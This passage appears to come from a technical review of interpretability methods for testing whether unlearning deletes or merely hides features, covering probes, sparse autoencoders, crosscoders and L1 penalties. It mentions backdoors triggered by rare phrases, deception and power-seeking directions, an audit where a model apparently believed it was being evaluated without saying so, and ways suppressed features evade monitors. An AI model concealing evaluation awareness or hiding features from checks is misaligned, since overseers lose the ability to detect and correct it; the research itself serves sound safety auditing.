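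A feature may be linear, active and in the right layer, but account for little of that layer's variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on strings of 32 binary inputs. One output had to copy a single input (the easy feature), and the other had to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (the hard feature). The network learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Researchers often compress activations to their principal components, the directions of greatest variance, before they analyse them. With only two components, a network's output for the easy feature was still perfect, but its output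 for the hard one stayed at chance with fewer than four.

Penalties on a probe's weights have a similar bias. A probe needs weights twice as large to get the same output from a signal half as large, which makes a penalty on squared weights four times as large. A feature with small variance can still be important. In the 2024 experiments, adding or subtracting the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input, and the change needed was smaller than for the easy feature.

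Finally, the researcher's label may not match what the network represents. The exclusive-or of X and Y can be computed as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the intermediate quantities differ. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether networks represented these quantities more strongly than the hard feature itself. They replaced the single label with a separate label for every pattern of the relevant inputs, which covers any way of combining them. This alone did not close the gap with the easy feature, but the gap vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first. For natural concepts, nobody can list all the patterns. If a model's category is "infectious agents" and the label is "viruses", a probe that recovers the model's category perfectly will still misclassify every bacterium as a virus.

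### How many test examples a failed probe needs

The number of test examples limits what a failure can show, even if the probe is good. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. They adopted the usual standard of 80% power, meaning a test should detect a real effect at least four times in five.

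Suppose a feature is present in half the test inputs, and a probe's true accuracy is 55%. We want to distinguish this from guessing, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points that cut off the top 5% and the top 20% of a standard normal distribution. The required number of test examples is

n = [(1.645 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.842 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 616,

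or about 620. With that many, an accuracy above 53.3% counts as a detection. With only 100 test examples, the threshold rises to about 58%, and the test misses this probe roughly three times out of four.

The number of test examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so telling 52% from 50% takes about 3,900. A test set of about this size would be needed to show that the probe in the earlier example, which had too little training data, did better than chance. The calculation also assumes independent examples, and passages from one document provide less evidence than the same number from different documents.

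A failed probe is more informative if the researcher reports the range of accuracies consistent with the data. If a probe gets 51% of 620 examples right, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 54.3%. This is evidence against a true accuracy of 60%, but not against 53%.

### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

The opposite error is to credit the network with something that the probe gets from elsewhere, often from the text itself. *The Illusion of Intent* examines linear probes that detect malicious requests from the activations of language models. Removing highly predictive words from the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is much worse than guessing, because the probes now ranked most harmless requests above malicious ones. They had depended on vocabulary that happened to differ between the two groups. Deleting words can also delete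 real evidence of intent, so the study separately compares harmless and malicious prompts that share their vocabulary.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, found a similar problem with probes that seemed to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in the model Qwen3-14B. The probes were 100% accurate, but each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, and the benchmarks' formats explained all of the separation. Such a probe can't show whether a feature has been removed, because the telltale words or formats are still in the test inputs after unlearning, so the score can stay high even if the feature is gone.

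A flexible probe can also learn the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this danger by giving probes a task with arbitrary answers. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on the control task only by identifying words and memorising their labels. The difference between real and control accuracy is the probe's selectivity. They trained these probes on the first layer of ELMo above the word embeddings:

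| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's next layer, at 96.6%, but their selectivity was higher there, at 31.4.

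A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

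*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a probe's success on random labels can depend on the activations as well as the probe. Activations encode which word they came from, and the word determines its random label, so high control accuracy may partly reflect how easily a probe can identify words in that layer. This objection limits what selectivity can show about the probe alone, but 97% accuracy on the real task still means less if the same probe gets 93% on random labels.

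### Measuring the effort of extraction

Voita and Titov measure how hard a probe has to work as well as how well it does in the end. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the code, she sends a first small block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they retrain after every block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total for n labels from K classes is

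L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on everything up to block i.

If 100 examples are enough to train a probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, encoding 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 237 bits in total, with 100 bits for the first 100 labels and 0.152 bits for each of the other 900. If the probe learns nothing until it has seen 500 examples, the total is 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed more data. Another version of the code, which instead counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results.

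On ELMo's bottom layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Description length corrected this misleading result, because the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Accuracy was misleading for eight of the ten probe designs tested, while description length was right for all ten. After unlearning, a longer code at the same final accuracy would indicate that the feature is still there but harder to extract.

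### Why no single probe avoids both errors

Enlarging the family V never increases the uncertainty left by its best predictor. A small family may miss a feature that the network uses, but a large enough one can extract any property of the prompt from almost any language model, trained or not, because the activations identify the prompt. Changing the family's size to avoid one of these errors makes the other more likely. Replacing a linear probe with a neural-network probe raised the AUROC for "country" from 0.487 to 0.987, but on parts of speech it raised accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered selectivity by 21.5 points.

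Pimentel and colleagues reject the trade-off and recommend the most accurate probe available. Any probe's average log loss is at least H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. Their position is consistent if the question is about Shannon information, but for a property of the prompt, that answer is already known. Hewitt and Liang ask how the network has organised the information, and answering that requires limiting the probe.

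When testing a claim that training removed a feature, the more dangerous error is to miss a feature that is still there. Strong probes, several layers and large samples are therefore the right starting point, and control tasks and description length help to interpret what the probes find. But a strong probe can fail to learn a code that it could represent, as Akbari and colleagues found with their neural-network probes. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a system compute on data without decrypting it. A network that worked this way could use a feature at every layer while every practical probe scored at chance.

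## Can activations be decomposed into a complete list of features?

Nobody can show that any current method gives a complete list of a network's features. A complete list would let researchers find a feature without first naming it and supplying labelled examples. Every probe requires both steps, which nobody can carry out for an unknown backdoor.

### The case for enumerating features

Elhage and colleagues write that a developer with a complete list of features could conclude that a certain feature does not exist, or that it takes no part in a certain circuit, meaning a group of connected units that carries out one computation. The list would also cover dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They put more weight on the claim about circuits, since any model of the world will represent bad behaviour too. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports directions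 for deception and power-seeking in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and gives a similar warning that a model that represents lies may not be able to lie, and may not lie even if it can.

Without superposition, listing the features would be fairly easy. If every neuron stood for one feature, a researcher could read the list off neuron by neuron. If the features instead had perpendicular directions, the researcher could find one, delete its direction and search what was left. Superposition rules this out because deleting one direction damages the features that overlap with it, as in the triangle. The list also has to cover the features that any input can activate, and a list made from a narrow set of texts may omit features that only other texts activate.

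### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Elhage and colleagues suggested sparse coding as one way to recover the list of features from an ordinary trained network. Sparse coding takes many activations from one layer and looks for a large set of directions such that each activation is close to a sum of just a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do this while the network under study stays fixed.

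Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation x into one number for each dictionary entry:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned set of weights and bᵢ is a learned offset, usually negative, so fᵢ stays at zero unless the reading eᵢ·x is large enough. "Latent" is a clearer and more neutral name for an entry than "feature", which many researchers use, because an entry may not correspond to anything the network uses.

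The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

The directions d₁ to d_F are the dictionary, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ · (f₁|d₁| + … + f_F|d_F|).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity term that penalizes using many latents at once. The sparsity term includes the lengths |dᵢ| because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making each fᵢ tiny and each dᵢ very long.

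An SAE with three latents, using the triangle's directions in both layers and no offsets, would decompose the activation (1, 0) into latent values of 1, 0 and 0 and rebuild it exactly. If A and B were both present, it would give each a value of 0.5 and rebuild the activation at only half its size. Like superposition, SAEs therefore depend on features seldom occurring together.

The sparsity term also sets a minimum strength below which the SAE misses a feature. Suppose a feature adds an amount *a* to the activation along a direction that nothing else uses, and the SAE reconstructs *s* of it. The loss is (*a* − *s*)² + λ*s*, which is lowest at *s* = *a* − λ/2 if *a* is above λ/2, and at *s* = 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 is reconstructed as 1.5. If unlearning reduces its strength to 0.1, the SAE returns zero, just as it would if the feature were absent. A linear probe has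 no such threshold and could still tell 0.1 from 0 if there were little noise. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty. TopK keeps only the *k* most active latents for each input, so it can still miss a weak feature when *k* other latents are more active.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 12 million were live.

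### Looking up a concept

To find the latents for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. A language model described each latent based on the texts that activated it most, and a person judged whether any description specifically named the concept. A researcher who has labelled examples can instead rank all the latents by how much more active they are on inputs with the concept than on inputs without it.

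To show that a feature takes no part in a circuit, a researcher also needs to set the latent to zero and see whether the output changes. Templeton and colleagues did this for a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". Of the two latents that did most to make the model answer "sad" rather than "happy", one represented wanting time to oneself and the other represented sadness. A latent's level of activity was a poorer guide to its effect. Excluding latents that respond to the start of any text, the second and third most active ones responded to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". Setting latents to zero tests only the prompts that the researcher tries and the latents that the dictionary contains.

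To check a removal, a developer can find the concept's SAE latents in the original model, run the same inputs through the treated model, and see whether those latents are still active. Jang and colleagues also used SAEs to choose the features for their restoration test on image models. If the latents stay active, the feature has probably survived, but if they don't, deletion is only one of several possible explanations.

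### Dictionaries for two models

One explanation is that training has changed the feature's direction, while the old encoder still reads the original one. If the direction turns by 80 degrees, a feature of strength 2 gives a reading of only 2 × cos 80°, or about 0.35. With an offset of −0.5, the latent is inactive even though the feature is as strong as before. Measuring the reconstruction error on the treated model is a partial check. If the error rises on exactly the inputs that should contain the concept, the old dictionary no longer fits the activations there, and the inactive latent is only weak evidence that the feature is gone.

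The developer could train a second SAE on the treated model, but would then have to work out which latents in the two SAEs correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. For each input, it computes a single set of latents from the activations of the old and new models together. Each latent has two decoder vectors, one for each model. If training has only changed a feature's direction, the feature keeps its latent, but the new model's decoder vector points in a different direction. The length of each vector indicates how strong the feature is in that model. If the lengths are similar, both models have the feature, and if the new model's vector is close to zero, the feature seems to have gone.

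That last inference fails for weak features. The usual crosscoder penalizes the lengths in both models, so the earlier calculation applies to each model separately. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 in the old model and 0.1 in the new one gets lengths in the ratio 1.5 to 0. The crosscoder then lists the feature as present only in the old model, even though the new model still has it in suppressed form. The method is useful for finding possible changes, including ones nobody predicted, but a developer still has to test each apparent deletion with a probe trained on the new model.

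### How complete is the dictionary?

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their SAEs had features for facts that Claude 3 Sonnet could state. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the SAE with 34 million latents.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and found that whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it occurred in text. Common elements almost always had a latent, but rare ones did not. In all three SAEs, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, this is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens.

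A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest SAE had. If an SAE has to see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion too. Compute scales roughly with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would rise by a factor of about 83 × 83, or 6,900. This assumes that the share of live latents stays the same, but it fell from 98% in the smallest SAE to 35% in the largest. Rare concepts matter even for ordinary unlearning. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people of modest fame, including several members of their own team, who presumably appear in well under one token in a million.

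A developer may be able to use a smaller dictionary for a known topic. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text or in the model's mattered, because the two texts were so similar. If the SAE's text is what matters, a small dictionary trained on text with a lot of virology could contain latents that a general one lacks. But someone has to choose virology first, which a complete list was supposed to make unnecessary.

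A missing latent also doesn't mean the information is missing. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. One concept can also occupy many latents. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest.

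Some features may not fit the format because they need more than one direction. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and computes "three hours later" by rotating the point. An SAE can only approximate the circle with separate directions. With eight evenly spaced latents, one of them active at a time, the squared error is up to sin²(180°/8), or 15% of the squared length. With 24 latents it is up to 1.7%. Adding latents can always reduce the error, but no single latent represents the time of day. Deleting the latent for 3 p.m. would leave its neighbours and the circle in place.

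### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of Claude 3 Sonnet, so the borough test can reveal gaps but can't measure how much of the full list an SAE has found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction.

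In the more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Each of the four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The reconstruction score therefore did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in how many features the SAEs recovered.

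With frequencies spread this way, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss the entire rarest half with almost no effect on its score. A backdoor that responds to one unusual phrase would be in that half.

Even when no feature was rarer than the others, only TopK recovered most of them (99.9%). The other three methods recovered almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features. It differs from TopK only in limiting the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this looser limit allowed more solutions that reconstruct the activations well from the wrong directions.

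They then tested whether the usual quality scores could detect such a failure in a real model. They trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions that kept some parts at or near random values. In the version that did best, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
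|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the latents' descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than the scores suggest, because the required cosine of 0.8 leaves considerable freedom. A direction can meet this requirement and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in this layer of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder completely, the variance explained dropped to 0.58, and when they fixed the encoder completely, it dropped to 0.60. Even so, an SAE with fully random decoder directions matched the trained SAE's score of 0.70 at predicting a concept from its single best latent. Among tens of thousands of latents,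 some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A latent that matches "virology" and stops activating after unlearning is therefore only weak evidence that the developer has found the model's own virology feature.

### Absorption, residue and disagreement between runs

A latent can also have a convincing description but fail to activate in many of the cases it describes, which researchers call absorption. Suppose that words beginning with "ab" activate two features of strength 1, one for the initial "a" and one for "ab", along perpendicular directions. If each feature has its own latent, the sparsity term adds 2λ to the loss. If a single latent represents the combined direction, its activation is √2, and the sparsity term adds only about 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to produce an "ab" latent that also represents the "a" feature, and the general "a" latent doesn't activate on those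 words.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) observed this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, using SAEs for text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 512 latents, the latent for an initial "a" was active on 96% of the examples that began with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the initial "a" latent was active on 24% of them, and a separate "ab" latent was active on 87%. Similarly, a latent described as "viruses" might never activate on texts about smallpox because a smallpox latent has absorbed the virus feature for those texts. A developer who looked only at the "viruses" latent would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent smallpox as a virus.

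A feature can also survive in the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which in Claude 3 Sonnet was up to 35% of the variance. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that when a language model runs on reconstructions from the best SAEs of the time instead of the real activations, its ability to predict the next word usually falls to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The unreconstructed part must therefore contain much that the model uses. Bushnaq thought that many people outside interpretability research don't realise this, partly because almost all SAE papers report the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. An SAE that captured only half of the features, or a tenth, might raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

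SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Each SAE's latents were paired one to one with the reference's, and a pair counted as a match if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents matched after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. Pairs with only moderate similarity could be meaningless. In one, the first latent responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

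More data would not fully solve this problem. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting weights also learned substantially different latents. So if a developer trains separate SAEs on the original and treated models, and only the original model's SAE has a latent for the forgotten topic, the cause may be the unlearning or just the second run of SAE training. To tell these apart, the developer has to train several SAEs on the original model and see how often the latent is missing.

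### What defenders of SAEs reply

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method. In reply to Bushnaq, Leo Gao, who has trained SAEs on GPT-4, agreed that the damage should be expressed as lost computing power, but also wanted to judge SAEs by how well people can explain their latents. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that he thought the conversion to computing power was hard to do reliably, and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors. An SAE that misses some features can still help researchers generate hypotheses, but it can't be used to prove that a feature is absent.

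Peng and colleagues make a more ambitious defence. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, each with a positive strength. They prove that if the inputs combine these features in enough different ways, the list is unique in the sense that any shorter list that reproduces every activation exactly must use at least 2K directions for some inputs. On this theory a complete list of features is well defined, even if nobody has found one. The circular time of day would violate the condition on combinations, because its strengths along two directions always vary together.

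They also prove that a good SAE that is too small for the full list still recovers true features, starting with the most common. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the features that smaller ones find. In their embedding models, about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Absorption also seemed to be temporary, since the general latent for an initial "a" deteriorated at intermediate sizes but recovered in the largest SAEs. The deterioration disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at once as the largest, so an overly strict sparsity limit may have caused it.

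These results are evidence that SAEs find something real, at least in embedding models. They give little support to a claim that a feature is absent, because an SAE that finds the most common features first will miss the rarest until it has found all the others. The number of features the proof covers also grows slowly with dictionary size. It grows only as the square root if the frequency of the r-th most common feature falls as 1/r², although many more features were recoverable in simulations.

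Disagreement between runs may also be less serious than it appears from the matching scores. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and co-authors in which the unstable latents carried little of the signal and lay in small groups of dimensions that recurred from run to run. In that case, the SAEs find the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes. A developer checking a removal therefore has reason to compare whole groups of directions between the models before and after training.

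In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejects the premise that networks need unfolding. He is a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who worked on the original evidence for superposition, and he now thinks that he and his co-authors misread it. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. If he is right, researchers could list features by going through the neurons, as Elhage and colleagues imagined for a network without superposition. But he presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages. A suppressed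 feature would appear as weak activity, so a list based on each neuron's main job could easily omit it.

### From complete lists to practical monitoring

The research groups that did most to pursue full decomposition have since turned to other goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Another is that investigators need to explain actual incidents of misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier,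 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* introduced a new variant in June 2026. Some newer tools do not use a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one. One language model turns an activation into a written description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

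A description of this kind can reveal a feature that nobody thought to probe for, which was part of the appeal of enumeration. A feature's omission from the description is much weaker evidence that the feature is absent. Training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and a short text, like an SAE, can omit a weak feature while barely worsening the reconstruction. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

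## Does a penalty delete a feature or hide it?

A penalty can either delete a feature or hide it. It makes an unwanted activation or output small, but a probe may still detect the small signal that remains, and later layers may amplify it. In one set of small networks with known features, a penalty hid a feature without removing it when the hidden layer was fixed, but the feature almost disappeared when that layer could also change.

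### What an L1 penalty does to one activation

The sparsity penalty on activations, also called an L1 penalty, affects a network much as it affects an SAE: weak features disappear and stronger ones shrink. If a feature would have activation t without the penalty, and any other activation a costs half the squared error, training minimises

½(t − a)² + λa, with a ≥ 0.

The slope, a − t + λ, is zero at a = t − λ, and positive for every allowed a if t is below λ. The minimum is therefore at

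a = max(t − λ, 0)

The threshold was λ/2 for the SAE only because its loss had no factor of ½. A penalty on the squared activation has no threshold. Minimising ½(t − a)² + ½λa² gives a = t/(1 + λ), so every feature shrinks by the same factor and none reaches zero.

If errors on a feature count I times as much, the L1 threshold falls to λ/I. Elhage and colleagues similarly remarked that L1 on hidden activations removes features below some level of importance. They expected it to most affect features not aligned with single neurons. A feature of strength a on one neuron incurs a penalty of λa. If its direction is spread equally over four neurons, each has activation a/2 and the penalty is 2λa, so the feature must be twice as strong to avoid removal.

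### How rescaling evades the penalty

The formula assumes that the next layer's weights stay the same, but training changes them too. Suppose a ReLU unit has activation h, and the next layer multiplies it by v. If we divide the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and multiply v by c, the activation becomes h/c, because ReLU(z/c) = ReLU(z)/c. Its contribution to the next layer is still (h/c) · (cv) = hv. The network computes the same function, but the penalty on this unit is divided by c. With c = 100, an activation of 2 becomes 0.02.

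Someone who judged removal by activation size would wrongly conclude that the feature was almost gone. A linear probe without a penalty on its own weights would avoid this mistake because it can also multiply its weights by 100.

The SAE penalty described earlier includes the decoder lengths to block this loophole. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead fixes every length at 1. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) finds that adding layers to the decoder generally leaves the loophole open unless something restricts the decoder's weights. A limit on the number of active latents avoids the loophole, because dividing an activation by 100 does not make it inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that equal activations in two dictionaries may have unequal effects because their decoder lengths can differ. Comparing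 a network before and after a penalty therefore requires multiplying each activation by the size of its outgoing weights.

The loophole does not exist in the main toy model of Elhage and colleagues, because the decoder uses the same weights as the encoder. Dividing those weights by c divides the reconstructed signal by c². This may be part of why L1 worked so well there. Most networks have separate weights in successive layers, so the loophole exists in them. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, discourages extreme rescaling but still allows some.

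L1 penalties can silence neurons in language models. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) applied one to the feedforward layers during training. At the recommended strength, over 30% of the neurons were never active during a training step of about a million tokens, with no evident effect on downstream performance. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that a mild L1 penalty could reduce superposition slightly with essentially no loss of performance. But silent neurons are not proof that any features were removed. Other neurons may now represent those features, and a neuron that responds to something occurring once in ten million tokens would usually count as silent too.

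### Small activations that a later step restores

A network can also undo the shrinkage without changing any weights, if it normalises its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, described a case in language models. They wanted each neuron to represent one feature, so they replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger numbers. SoLU multiplies each number by its share. For a layer of four neurons, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a strong signal on one neuron keeps almost all of its size. It turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so a weaker signal spread over two neurons loses nearly two thirds of its size.

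With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU removed this loss. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which cancels any overall rescaling. It turns (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result it gives for the original (1, 1, 0, 0).

In a blinded test, evaluators quickly found a plausible meaning for about 60% of the neurons in SoLU models with up to 40 layers, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the difference was smaller, at 42% compared with 33%. Elhage and colleagues suspected that other features were still present as small activations that LayerNorm enlarged again. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Among examples that activated it weakly,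 unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before. This check was informal and not blinded, but the recovery in performance also suggests that the models depended on what SoLU had suppressed.

The team later became more pessimistic about the blinded test because it used only the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. A test for removal in these models should include weak activations and check for the feature both before and after LayerNorm.

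### Penalising weights during unlearning

An L1 penalty on all the weights is harder to evade. For one ReLU unit, let w and v now stand for the summed absolute sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights. Dividing the incoming weights by c and multiplying the outgoing weights by c changes the penalty to w/c + cv, which can't fall below 2√(wv). The penalty can therefore approach zero only if the product wv does. Normalisation weakens this protection, because shrinking all the weights just before a normalising step doesn't change the network's outputs.

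Jia, Liu and colleagues used this penalty to help unlearning in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023). Their L1-sparse unlearning method fine-tunes the model on the retain set and adds γ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. They hoped that weights needed only for the forget set would shrink, while training on the retain set would preserve the others. The method worked best when γ started high and declined steadily, which gave the model time to recover its accuracy.

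They tested it on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with a random tenth of the training images as the forget set. The treated model misclassified 5.35% of these images, compared with 5.41% for a retrained reference model. They also used a membership inference attack, which uses a model's confidence to predict whether an image was in its training data. The attack labelled 12.7% of the forget set as unseen for the treated model and 13.1% for the reference. Unlearning took 2.5 minutes, compared with 42 for retraining, but the treated model's accuracy on new images was 91.3%, compared with 94.4% for the reference.

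Jia and colleagues also tried deleting 95% of the weights before unlearning. When the model had to forget a whole class, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set made the full model wrong on only 22.5% of that class. The pruned model was wrong on 73.6%, still short of the reference's 100%. For a related method, gradient ascent, they proved a bound on the distance between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models, which shrinks as more weights are fixed at zero. The choice of weights to delete also matters, since a pruning method that relied heavily on the training data, including the forget set, gave no benefit.

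These experiments tested only the models' outputs, not their hidden layers. Jang and colleagues later applied their restoration test to the L1-sparse method.

### Suppression in a network with known features

Samanta and colleagues studied a network small enough for them to trace each feature's contribution. Its input is a list x of 16 numbers, one per feature. Each feature is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and has a strength between 0.2 and 1 when present. The encoder compresses the list into a hidden layer of four numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original:

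h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

In the main experiments, features A and B are an antipodal pair, meaning that their directions in the hidden layer are exactly opposite. The encoder stays fixed, so training can change only the decoder weights U and the biases b.

Removing B's direction from the hidden layer would damage A. Let u and v be the unit directions of A and B, with cosine ρ. We can write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) · s, where s is a unit direction perpendicular to v. If a linear edit P leaves u unchanged and sends v to zero, applying it to both sides gives

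Ps = u / √(1 − ρ²).

So the edit must stretch anything along s by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.15 at ρ = −0.5 and about 7 at ρ = −0.99. At ρ = −1 no such edit exists. When Samanta and colleagues removed B's direction from 30 antipodal networks, the mean squared error on A rose from 0.020 to 0.046. The erasure formula LEACE raised it to 0.044. Suppressing B in the decoder left the error at 0.020, because each output has its own decoder weights.

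To suppress B, they trained the network normally and then added the square of B's output to the loss. For an input with B at strength t, an output of y then costs

(y − t)²/16 + y²,

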